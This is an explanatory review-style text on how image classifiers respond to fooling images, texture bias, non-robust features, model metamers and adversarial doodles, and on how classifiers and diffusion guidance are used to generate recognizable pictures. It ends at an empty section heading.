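$$B_{\text{shape}}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

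The networks may favor texture because ImageNet rarely requires anything else. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that processes an image only as separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels and adds up the evidence from each. These patches are too small to show an object's outline, yet the network reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. A network that adds up local evidence should also become more confident when a pattern repeats, as AlexNet did with the repeated parts in evolved images.

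The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. After training on these pictures, the patch network reached only 10.0% accuracy on them, while the normal ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. So ResNet-50 can use shape, but ordinary training does little to encourage this.

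### Silhouettes, glass figurines and outlines

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) removed objects' normal texture in several ways. People easily recognized the objects in pilot tests. The table shows VGG-19's results.

| Images | First choice correct | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 5 of 40 by shape, 4 of 40 by texture | 8 by shape, 7 by texture |
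| Photographs of glass figurines | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

For the outline drawings, the correct label ranked 328th out of 1,000 on average. "Envelope" was among the top five guesses for 19 of the 40 drawings, and "corkscrew" for 15. Baker and colleagues suspect that "envelope" appeared so often because photographs of envelopes also show thin black lines on white.

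VGG-19 usually chose neither the shape's class nor the texture's for the silhouettes, so the results don't show a simple preference for texture. It gave the shape's label more probability than the texture's for 14 of 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals. A drawing program that relies on such a classifier may therefore have more trouble with animals.

In a further experiment, Baker and colleagues separated overall shape from local detail. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of research, they used silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. Rearranging the parts reduced people's accuracy to 28% but did not change the networks' labels. When they kept the overall shape but altered the contour locally, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. Baker and colleagues conclude that these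 networks can use short stretches of edge but not the shape of a whole object.

### Whether the texture result holds up

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three problems with the cat-and-elephant test. The "texture" often includes color and pieces of outline. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the network receives much more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. People answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

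The shape-bias score depends partly on the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture from the test images raised an ordinary network's shape bias about as much as training on repainted photographs did. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), the score has another weakness. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets 20 images right by shape and 80 by texture has a shape bias of 20%, and so does one that gets 2 right by shape and 8 by texture.

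Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and a range of networks. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a smoothing filter weakened the texture. It kept 83% when the researchers cut each picture into a three by three grid and shuffled the blocks, but only 28% with a six by six grid. With the finer grid, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

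Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely mostly on local shape. The 80% figure needs some caution because, by their own measurements, the filter left about half of the texture in place. But both sides agree that the older networks depend heavily on small-scale detail and can do without much of the overall arrangement, which is what matters most for drawings. The 83% after coarse shuffling shows this.

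### Why drawings are a hard case

A line drawing keeps an object's outline and leaves out most of what these networks use. A photograph classifier may therefore give a good drawing a low score, as VGG-19 did with all 40 outlines. It may also give a high score to a scribble whose crossing lines happen to form the right local pattern, such as one resembling fur. Both errors push a drawing program toward the scribble. This could explain Akten and Grierson's meerkat, although nobody has tested which features raised Inception-v3's confidence in it.

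Besides texture, unfamiliarity could explain the missed drawings. Geirhos and colleagues' networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings, but the researchers point out that networks generally handle unfamiliar kinds of image badly. A network trained only on photographs might fail on drawings even if it relied on shape.

Training on sketches helps classifiers a great deal. *A Lightweight Convolutional Neural Network for Real-Time Recognition of Hand-Drawn Geometric Shapes* (2026) reports that when researchers collected the TU-Berlin sketches in 2012, people identified 73% of them correctly and a classifier trained on sketches identified 56%. The classifier that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested in 2024 scored 74.9%, about the same as people. *SketchMamba* (2026) reports 94.9% accuracy on 58 categories from the Quick, Draw! game, and its model came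 within a tenth of that accuracy once 70% of a sketch had been drawn.

The two sets of sketches aren't comparable. With 58 categories there are fewer possible wrong answers than with TU-Berlin's 250, and the drawings also differ in quality. *SEA* (2026) found that a model recognized TU-Berlin sketches with higher confidence than sketches from Quick, Draw!. Many Quick, Draw! sketches are unfinished because the game stops as soon as its model guesses the answer.

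General-purpose vision-language models can now find objects in sketches as well, but not very precisely. *Sketch-Omni* (2026) tested whether models could draw a box around a named object in a freehand sketch. Qwen3-VL found 70.2% of the objects when its box and the correct one had to share at least half of their combined area, but only 21.4% when they had to share at least 90%. A smaller model trained for sketches fell from 81.9% to 62.1%. The general model can evidently locate an object roughly but can't tell which strokes belong to it.

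### Features that predict labels but mean nothing to people

People can see texture and local edges. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that networks also use patterns too faint or strange for people to notice, and that these patterns do predict the label.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

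$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the most damaging small change δ to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is **non-robust**. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether robust or not.

To show that non-robust features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues relabeled a whole training set:

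1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they chose a new class, say "cat". In one version they chose it at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat.
3. They changed the pixels slightly until the classifier labeled the photograph "cat". To a person it still looked like the same dog.
4. They recorded "cat" as the correct label.
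5. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabeled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabeled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a classifier that learned from what people can see in those images would learn to call dogs "cat" and would get almost every test photograph wrong. The new classifier must have learned mainly from the small changes, and what it learned also held for unaltered photographs.

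### Objections to the relabeling experiment

Gabriel Goh objected that the small changes might carry a little ordinary, robust information about the new class. He showed that a classifier can get a small amount of accuracy from this information when the labels are random. But it can hardly explain the fixed-rule result, because the robust features in those images point mainly to the wrong class.

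Goh also noticed that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad, because it includes a useful, robust feature combined with a useless, fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that their experiments show more than the definition does, because a classifier trained on such combinations would not have done well on ordinary photographs.

Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that don't use predictive features, so a new classifier can't learn anything general from them. Ilyas and colleagues agree that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

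The patterns may not be entirely meaningless to people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that such changes can affect people's judgments as well. In an earlier experiment with images shown for about 70 milliseconds, such changes lowered people's accuracy by less than 10%, while networks misclassified the same images with high confidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses whether people would use these features if they could see them, or would dismiss them as artifacts.

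Ilyas and colleagues worked with slightly altered photographs, so their result is only indirect evidence about fooling images, but it suggests why some of them work on several networks. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar faint patterns. In a test of five designs, those that learned more from the relabeled images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for another network. If a pattern predicts "armadillo" in photographs, ordinary training doesn't teach a network to ignore it in static.

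### Whether people can guess the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned whether fooling images are as meaningless as they seem. They told people online that a machine had named some pictures and asked them to guess its answers. About 200 people took part in each of their main experiments. In the first, each person saw 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' CPPN images and chose between AlexNet's label for the image and a label from one of the other images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

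A random alternative is easy to rule out, since a round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. The second experiment therefore had people choose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". The third offered all 48 labels at once, and a variant of it just asked "What is this?". Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the percentage of people who did better than chance, which was between 81% and 98% in these experiments and the ones with static and digits.

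Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this measure exaggerates the agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random will match AlexNet once on average, so two matches count as better than chance. By Zhou and Firestone's method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a person chose the network's label.

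| Images and options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
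| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on as many as half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labeled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chainlink fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

In one of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the CPPN images each, with four labels to choose from for each image. Half of the people saw the network's label with three random ones and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. The other half saw it with three labels that the researchers had picked because they shared some visible feature with the image. For an image with a glowing orange curve, which AlexNet labeled "volcano", these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group chose the network's label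 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers chose those alternatives by eye to be tempting, so neither 28.5% nor 49.8% is a neutral measure of agreement. But AlexNet had the same alternatives, along with every other ImageNet class, and was still more than 99% confident. People could see the orange curve and knew it might belong to a volcano, but they had no reason to be sure.

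The kind of image also matters. Zhou and Firestone used static from Nguyen and colleagues' pixel search and noticed a small object in each picture, often near the center. When Dujmović and colleagues made static with gradients instead, people did no better than chance, and no image got reliable agreement. Images that fool many networks weren't any easier for people. With 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labeled alike, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were tempting.

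Zhou and Firestone's distinction between looking like an object and appearing to be one fits both sets of results. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be a dog. People can make this distinction, but a classifier can only choose the best label on its list. The golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball, so "bagel" is a sensible answer to a forced choice, but the blob would not satisfy someone who asked a program to draw a bagel.

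### Images that match a photograph inside the network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied what information a network discards as it classifies an image. They recorded a network's internal activity at a chosen stage as it processed a photograph. Then they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the resulting image produced nearly the same activity at that stage. The activity at all later stages then matches too, and so does the label. The researchers call the resulting image a **model metamer**, after the term for different mixtures of light that look like the same color.

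About 20 people in each experiment sorted such images into 16 categories. Metamers matched at an early stage of the network looked much like the original photographs. Many of those matched at one of the last stages looked like noise, and people did little better than chance at sorting them. The results held for all ten standard vision networks in the first two experiments, including five trained on larger datasets than ImageNet. Networks that learned without labels gave similar results.

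Networks trained on repainted photographs had a higher shape bias, but people found their metamers just as hard to recognize, so a preference for texture doesn't explain the difficulty. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize, though people still found those from late stages harder than natural images.

Other networks usually could not recognize metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50 either. Across all the vision networks and stages, people and other networks could largely recognize the same metamers. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network. The altered ImageNet photographs in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* were similarly specific to one network.

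A network can have both features it shares with other networks and features of its own, so this need not conflict with Ilyas and colleagues' evidence that networks share non-robust features. A procedure that starts from noise and optimizes an image for only one network can exploit either kind. Feather and colleagues also caution that their procedure may not sample a network's metamers evenly, so the ones it finds may not be typical.

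Metamers are also harder to detect with methods that rely on a network's features, such as those based on Mahalanobis distance. If a metamer matches a photograph at the layer the detector uses, the detector gets almost the same numbers for both and has little basis for telling them apart. *MAME*, a more recent method, uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

### Mistakes that people can describe

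Some of the features that mislead a network can be described in words. In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) looked for a few black pen strokes that change a network's label when someone draws them on a photograph. Each doodle is one or three smooth curves, 1.5 pixels wide. The program draws them with a renderer that can pass gradients back to the curves, and uses those gradients to move the curves so that confidence in the correct label falls. It also shifts the doodle at random during this process, because a person copying it by hand won't place the strokes exactly. Once the doodle changes the label, the program tries to make it smaller.

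Nara and Matsui tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained to recognize 101 kinds of object, on 400 photographs each. Twenty people then copied the successful doodles with ordinary paint programs.

| Network | Curves | Successful computer doodles | Still successful when copied by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 of 400 | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 of 400 | 208 |
| Vision transformer | 1 | 53 of 400 | 35 |
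| Vision transformer | 3 | 171 of 400 | 131 |

Nara and Matsui looked through the successful doodles for rules and tested these rules on new photographs. Three small circles on a helicopter make ResNet-50 label it an airplane. One curve on a leopard's body changes its label to "mayfly," and a line on a wrench changes its label to "umbrella." The researchers show several examples of each rule but don't report how often it fails.

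Some of the wrong labels had a possible explanation. In one case, a doodle hid the part of a crab that the network had relied on, according to a map of which areas influenced its answer. The network then relied on one of the crab's legs, which looks like an ant's, and labeled the picture "ant".

The doodles were fairly specific to one network. About a quarter of the hand-copied doodles that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled the vision transformer, and 20% or less of those that fooled the transformer also fooled ResNet-50. The doodles also only had to change a correct label on a real photograph, which is much easier than getting a chosen label on a blank page. But they show that a program can exploit a classifier's mistakes with a few pen strokes, without controlling every pixel, even when a person draws the strokes slightly wrong.

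## Getting recognizable images out of a classifier (2013–2022)

Researchers have raised classifiers' scores with recognizable pictures instead of scribble or static. They have done this with several networks, including CaffeNet, which Nguyen and colleagues had fooled in 2014. One method uses an image prior to restrict the search for high-scoring images to plausible pictures, without changing the classifier. Adversarial training changes the classifier and keeps the search almost as simple as before. Classifier guidance changes both, using a specially trained classifier to steer a generative model as it makes the picture.

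### Penalties on the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, searched for the image *I* that maximizes

$$S_c(I)-\lambda\|I\|_2^2$$

where $S_c(I)$ is the logit of class *c* and the second term is λ times the sum of the squared pixel values. They measured pixel values from the average ImageNet photograph, so the penalty grows as the image departs from that average. The search started at the average and followed the gradient.

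Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximized the class's logit, its score before softmax, because a search can raise the softmax probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. When they maximized the probability instead, the class was less visible in the pictures. Akten and Grierson's drawing program later used the probability as its reward, so it could also raise its reward by lowering the other classes' scores.

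The penalty discourages extreme colors but doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so it can't favor an object over static made by shuffling the same pixels. The published images still show recognizable parts of the class, often with several aspects of its appearance combined in one picture.

In *Inceptionism*, the Google blog post that introduced what became known as DeepDream, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used a prior that does depend on how pixels are arranged. They started from random noise and adjusted it toward a class such as "banana". This worked poorly until they also required the image to have statistics like those of photographs, in which neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors.

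Some of the resulting pictures showed what the network had learned. Its pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. A picture can therefore be recognizable and still wrong, although a person can see what is wrong with it.

In the best-known version of the technique, the program starts from an ordinary photograph and amplifies whatever one layer of the network responds to. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more birdlike, the network responds more strongly on the next pass, and eventually a detailed bird appears. Horizons tend to fill with towers, and leaves with birds and insects. Akten and Grierson's search also built on small accidents that raised the score, but DeepDream starts with a photograph's colors and shapes, which probably helps. The blog post shows selected examples and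 reports no measurements.

### A generator as the prior

By 2016 researchers had tried many hand-designed priors, such as blurring the image during the search or shifting it slightly between steps. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) replaced these priors with a network that had learned to make images. The team included all three researchers who made the 2014 fooling images.

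Their generator, *G*, turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Researchers ran photographs through CaffeNet, recorded the activity at one of its last layers, and trained the generator to reconstruct each photograph from that activity. The training rewarded reconstructions for matching the original pixel by pixel, producing similar activity in CaffeNet, and being classified as real by a discriminator.

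Nguyen and colleagues then kept the generator and the classifier fixed and searched for the best code:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\;\big(\Phi_h(G(y))-\lambda\|y\|\big)$$

Here *y* is the code, $\Phi_h$ is the logit of the wanted class, and λ, set to 0.005, gives a slight penalty to large codes. The gradient runs from the logit back through the picture to the code. Keeping each number in the code within its usual range for real photographs also improved the pictures substantially.

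The results included table lamps, lipsticks and birds with realistic colors and coherent overall shapes. The search could reach only pictures the generator could make, and the generator had learned to make photographs. CaffeNet had not changed, so it would still give high confidence to the old fooling images.

The researchers also report no correlation between how high the generator's images scored and how recognizable they were. They chose the search settings by looking at the pictures.

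### How much of the picture comes from the prior

A good enough generator might produce a convincing lamp with little help from the classifier. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks of CaffeNet's design on 2,000 classes each. Half of the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half contained altered photographs of the same kinds. For the first network, the altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. For the second, their color channels were swapped, and for the third, they were blurred.

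With the same generator, the search often produced coherent objects in natural colors for the ordinary classes, but cut-up objects, wrong colors and blur for the altered ones. The researchers conclude that the pictures closely reflect what the classifier has learned, and that their overall structure does not come from the prior alone. They see this as evidence against their earlier suggestion that such networks often ignore an object's overall shape.

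The test supports the first conclusion better than the second. Each network had to tell ordinary photographs from altered ones, so training with the cut-up pictures rewarded learning how an object's parts fit together. Ordinary ImageNet training rewards this much less, as Burgert and colleagues' tests with shuffled photographs suggest.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the prior supplies much of the structure. With CaffeNet as the classifier, a generator trained on one of CaffeNet's earlier layers typically produced pictures with repeated fragments, much like the fooling images, while the generator trained on a later layer produced far more coherent pictures. The researchers also tried a classifier trained on only a tenth of ImageNet, which got 20.2% of validation photographs right. The pictures made with it were worse than those made with a fully trained network but still recognizable.

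The generator also worked best with CaffeNet, the network used to train it. Pictures for GoogLeNet were less clear, and pictures for ResNet were worse still, although both networks are more accurate than CaffeNet. The researchers suggest that the two networks' designs are too different from CaffeNet's, or that gradients pass less well through deeper networks.

Even the best generator produced only texture for some classes. Dogs often came out as patches of fur instead of whole animals. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the training photographs. Only 4% of the Irish terrier pictures showed the whole dog in a typical pose, compared with 31% for table lamps, and a classifier that learns "terrier" mostly from close-ups has little basis for scoring a whole dog above a patch of fur. When the researchers moved the typical pictures into their own class and trained a new network, the search produced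 a whole terrier standing up.

### Adversarial training and a simple search

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, changed the classifier instead. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of each one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

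For each photograph *x* with label *y*, an inner search looks for the small change δ that raises the loss *L* most. The outer step then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the altered photograph. For ImageNet, the limit ε on the size of δ was 3, or about two brightness levels out of 255 per color value if the change is spread evenly.

A network trained this way can't depend on the faint, non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, because the inner search would reverse them. It has to use features that only a visible change can alter. The gradient of its class score should therefore point toward visible changes.

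To make a picture of a given class, Santurkar and colleagues started from a random sample of the class's typical colors. They calculated the average of every color value over the class's photographs and how the values vary together, then drew a sample from a multidimensional bell curve with the same averages and variation. This gives a rough layout of colors without a distinct object. From that seed $x_0$ they took 60 gradient steps to minimize the loss for the wanted label:

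$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le 40}L(x',y)$$

Different seeds lead to different pictures. The seed is also a weak prior, because a search for "frog" starts with the colors of frog photographs. The paper nevertheless presents the method as using no added prior.

The published samples, which Santurkar and colleagues picked at random, are varied and mostly recognizable. The same classifier could fill in missing parts of photographs and turn horses into zebras. One horse-and-zebra classifier, trained with a different limit on the changes, seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, so raising its "horse" score changed the background instead of the animal.

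The ImageNet classifier was 45% accurate on photographs, compared with 57.4% for the AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues fooled in 2014. This fits Akten's observation that a more accurate classifier can be a worse critic, but accuracy itself is unlikely to be the cause, since the two networks also differ in their training.

A search guided by the classifier also turned hand-drawn animals into realistic pictures. It started from sketches by a graduate student with no art training and changed them to raise the score of a chosen class. The results kept the main features of each sketch and gained fur, shading and a background. This is the paper's closest example to the drawing problem, but a person supplied the shape. The search then moved from the line drawing toward a photograph, which suggests that the classifier scored photographic detail above bare lines. A search limited to pen strokes that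 can't produce such detail might still end in scribble.

### Why a classifier's score flatters these images

Researchers often judge generated pictures by the Inception Score, which they compute with an Inception network trained on ImageNet. Akten and Grierson's Inception-v3 belongs to the same family. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}\Big)$$

where $p(y|x)$ is the network's confidence in label *y* for one picture and $p(y)$ is its average over all the pictures. The score is high if the network is confident about each picture and the labels vary.

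The other common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, for which lower is better. It compares the Inception network's internal features for generated and real pictures:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ is the average of the features and Σ describes how they vary together, for real (*r*) and generated (*g*) images. Santurkar and colleagues compared their pictures with those of BigGAN, the leading generative adversarial network of the time.

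| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN on Inception Score but did much worse on the other measure. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. The search raises one classifier's confidence, which often raises the confidence of other classifiers too, including the one used to compute the Inception Score. BigGAN trains against a discriminator, so its pictures should match real photographs more closely.

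The Inception Score is a poor measure of realism. A set of 1,000 fooling images, one for each ImageNet class and each classified with 100% confidence, would score 1,000, about three times as high as real photographs.

The CIFAR-10 result, in which the robust classifier's pictures scored lower than BigGAN's, fits this explanation. The Inception network uses ImageNet's labels, so a search that raises the score of a CIFAR-10 class is less directly aligned with what the network measures.

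FID is harder to satisfy because the features must be distributed as they are for real photographs, which confidence alone won't achieve. But it also depends on one network. Noise-like metamers such as those Feather and colleagues made could in principle get an almost perfect FID if they matched the features of real photographs in the Inception network.

### Where robustness stops helping

The search that makes these pictures can move about 13 times as far from its seed as adversarial training moves a photograph. The training doesn't directly determine how the network scores images that far away. Borji's unrecognizable photographs showed that a robust classifier can also give high scores to meaningless images. Adversarial training seems instead to improve the direction of the gradient when the search starts from something with the colors of a photograph.

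Ordinary classifiers can also yield recognizable patterns if the search uses many photographs instead of one. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) looked for a single change that raises a class's score when added to many different photographs. Such a change can't rely on the details of any one photograph, so it has to contain something the network associates with the class in general. The resulting patterns showed recognizable shapes of the target class, even with networks that had no adversarial training. The researchers take this as evidence against the view that such networks' features don't match human perception.

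Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, combined an image prior with robust classifiers. They took two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers at a time and searched BigGAN's inputs for a picture that one would label, say, "lion" and the other "race car". The search minimized

$$-\log f_1(A|x)-\log f_2(B|x)$$

where $f_1(A|x)$ is one classifier's confidence in class *A* and $f_2(B|x)$ is the other's confidence in class *B*. With four classifiers and eight classes, this produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each picture.

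Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The majority of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Exactly one of the two classifiers matches any given choice, so the average for the four had to be 50%. One classifier could still have matched people nearly every time while the others matched them less often, but none did.

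Results for classifiers that the search had not targeted better show how much classifiers and people ordinarily disagree. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3% of choices on average, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that robustness directly constrains a classifier only near natural images.

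All of the pictures contained something like an object because BigGAN made them. In an earlier study, Golan and colleagues set robust classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 against each other by searching directly in pixel space, and often got unrecognizable images. The prior can keep a picture object-like, but it doesn't ensure that people see the object the classifier names. These pictures are a severe test because the search looked for disagreement between classifiers instead of the best image of, for example, a lion.

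### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, it receives photographs with different amounts of added noise and predicts that noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to steer those steps toward a chosen class. Their method follows from the rule for combining probabilities:

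$$p(x_{t-1}|x_t,y)\propto p(x_{t-1}|x_t)\,p(y|x_{t-1})$$

The diffusion model supplies the first factor, the plausibility of a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ given the current image $x_t$, and the classifier supplies the second. The diffusion model in effect provides the estimate of $p(x)$ that a discriminative classifier lacks.

At each step, the diffusion model proposes a bell curve of possible images with mean μ and variance Σ. If the logarithm of the classifier's confidence is nearly a straight line over that small range, multiplying the two factors just moves the mean. The program therefore draws the next image from

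$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t),\;\Sigma\big)$$

where the gradient points toward higher confidence in label *y* and *s* sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the model proposes a value of about 0.50 for one pixel with a variance of 0.01, and the gradient there is 3. At scale 1 the mean moves to 0.53, and at scale 10 it moves to 0.80.

The classifier has to judge noisy images throughout this process, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained one on photographs with the same kinds of noise added. A classifier downloaded from the web, like the one Akten and Grierson used, would not have been suitable.

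### When the confidence and the picture disagreed

The calculation suggests a scale of 1. Dhariwal and Nichol tried this scale with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels. The classifier's confidence in the intended classes was about 50% for the finished pictures, but the pictures did not show those classes. If that confidence had been accurate, about half of the pictures should have shown them. At larger scales, the confidence rose to nearly 100% and the pictures showed the intended classes, as in their Pembroke Welsh corgi example.

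The table covers 256 by 256 pixel images. Precision measures how many generated images fall within the range of real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety of real images the model covers.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
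| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

When a classifier guided a diffusion model trained without labels, guidance at scale 1 raised the classifier's confidence but lowered the Inception Score, which is computed with a different network. This suggests that the guidance had found errors specific to that classifier, even though a diffusion model was making the pictures. At scale 10, the classifier's confidence and the Inception Score both rose, and people could recognize the intended classes in the pictures.

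Stronger guidance from a faulty classifier gave better pictures, which may seem odd. Guidance at scale *s* is roughly equivalent to raising the classifier's confidence to the power *s*. At scale 1, a picture with 100% confidence gets only twice the weight of an equally plausible one with 50%. At scale 10, it gets about 1,000 times the weight. This helps if the pictures with the very highest confidence are usually classified correctly, which seems to be true of images that are plausible under a diffusion model but was not true of Akten and Grierson's tangles of lines.

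Guidance also reduces variety, as measured by recall, which fell from 0.63 to 0.44 for the model without labels and from 0.63 to 0.32 for the model with labels. With labels, increasing the guidance scale from 1 to 10 improved the Inception Score, which is based on a classifier's outputs, but worsened FID, which measures how closely the generated images match real photographs.

### Guidance without a classifier

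Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, noted that each step of classifier guidance changes the image along a classifier's gradient, which is also how adversarial examples are made. The Inception Score and FID also rely on a classifier, so they were concerned that guidance might improve these scores by fooling that classifier rather than by producing better images.

Their alternative needs no classifier. They trained one diffusion model on labeled photographs but hid the label at random for some of them, so the model could predict noise with or without a label. To make a picture of class *c*, the program combines the two predictions:

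$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c)=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here *z* is the noisy image, $\epsilon(z,c)$ is the noise predicted for class *c*, $\epsilon(z)$ is the prediction without a label, and *w* is the strength. The formula amplifies the difference the label makes to the prediction. Each step requires running the diffusion model twice.

On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, FID was 7.27 without guidance, 2.43 at a strength of 0.3 and 21.53 at a strength of 4. The Inception Score rose from 82 to 158 to 421. Classifier guidance produced the same trade-off, so Ho and Salimans conclude that a purely generative model can improve both measures without attacking a classifier.

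That shows good scores don't require an attack, but it doesn't rule one out in classifier guidance. The 421 is also higher than the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues measured for real photographs at a larger image size. The strongly guided pictures have saturated colors and vary less, so the Inception Score can exceed that of real photographs even without a classifier's gradient.

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) says that classifier-free guidance also gives better pictures in practice. This is because $p(z|y)$, the probability of the image given the label, has to account for the image's entire structure, while a classifier only has to capture what distinguishes the classes.

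### Guidance from a robust classifier

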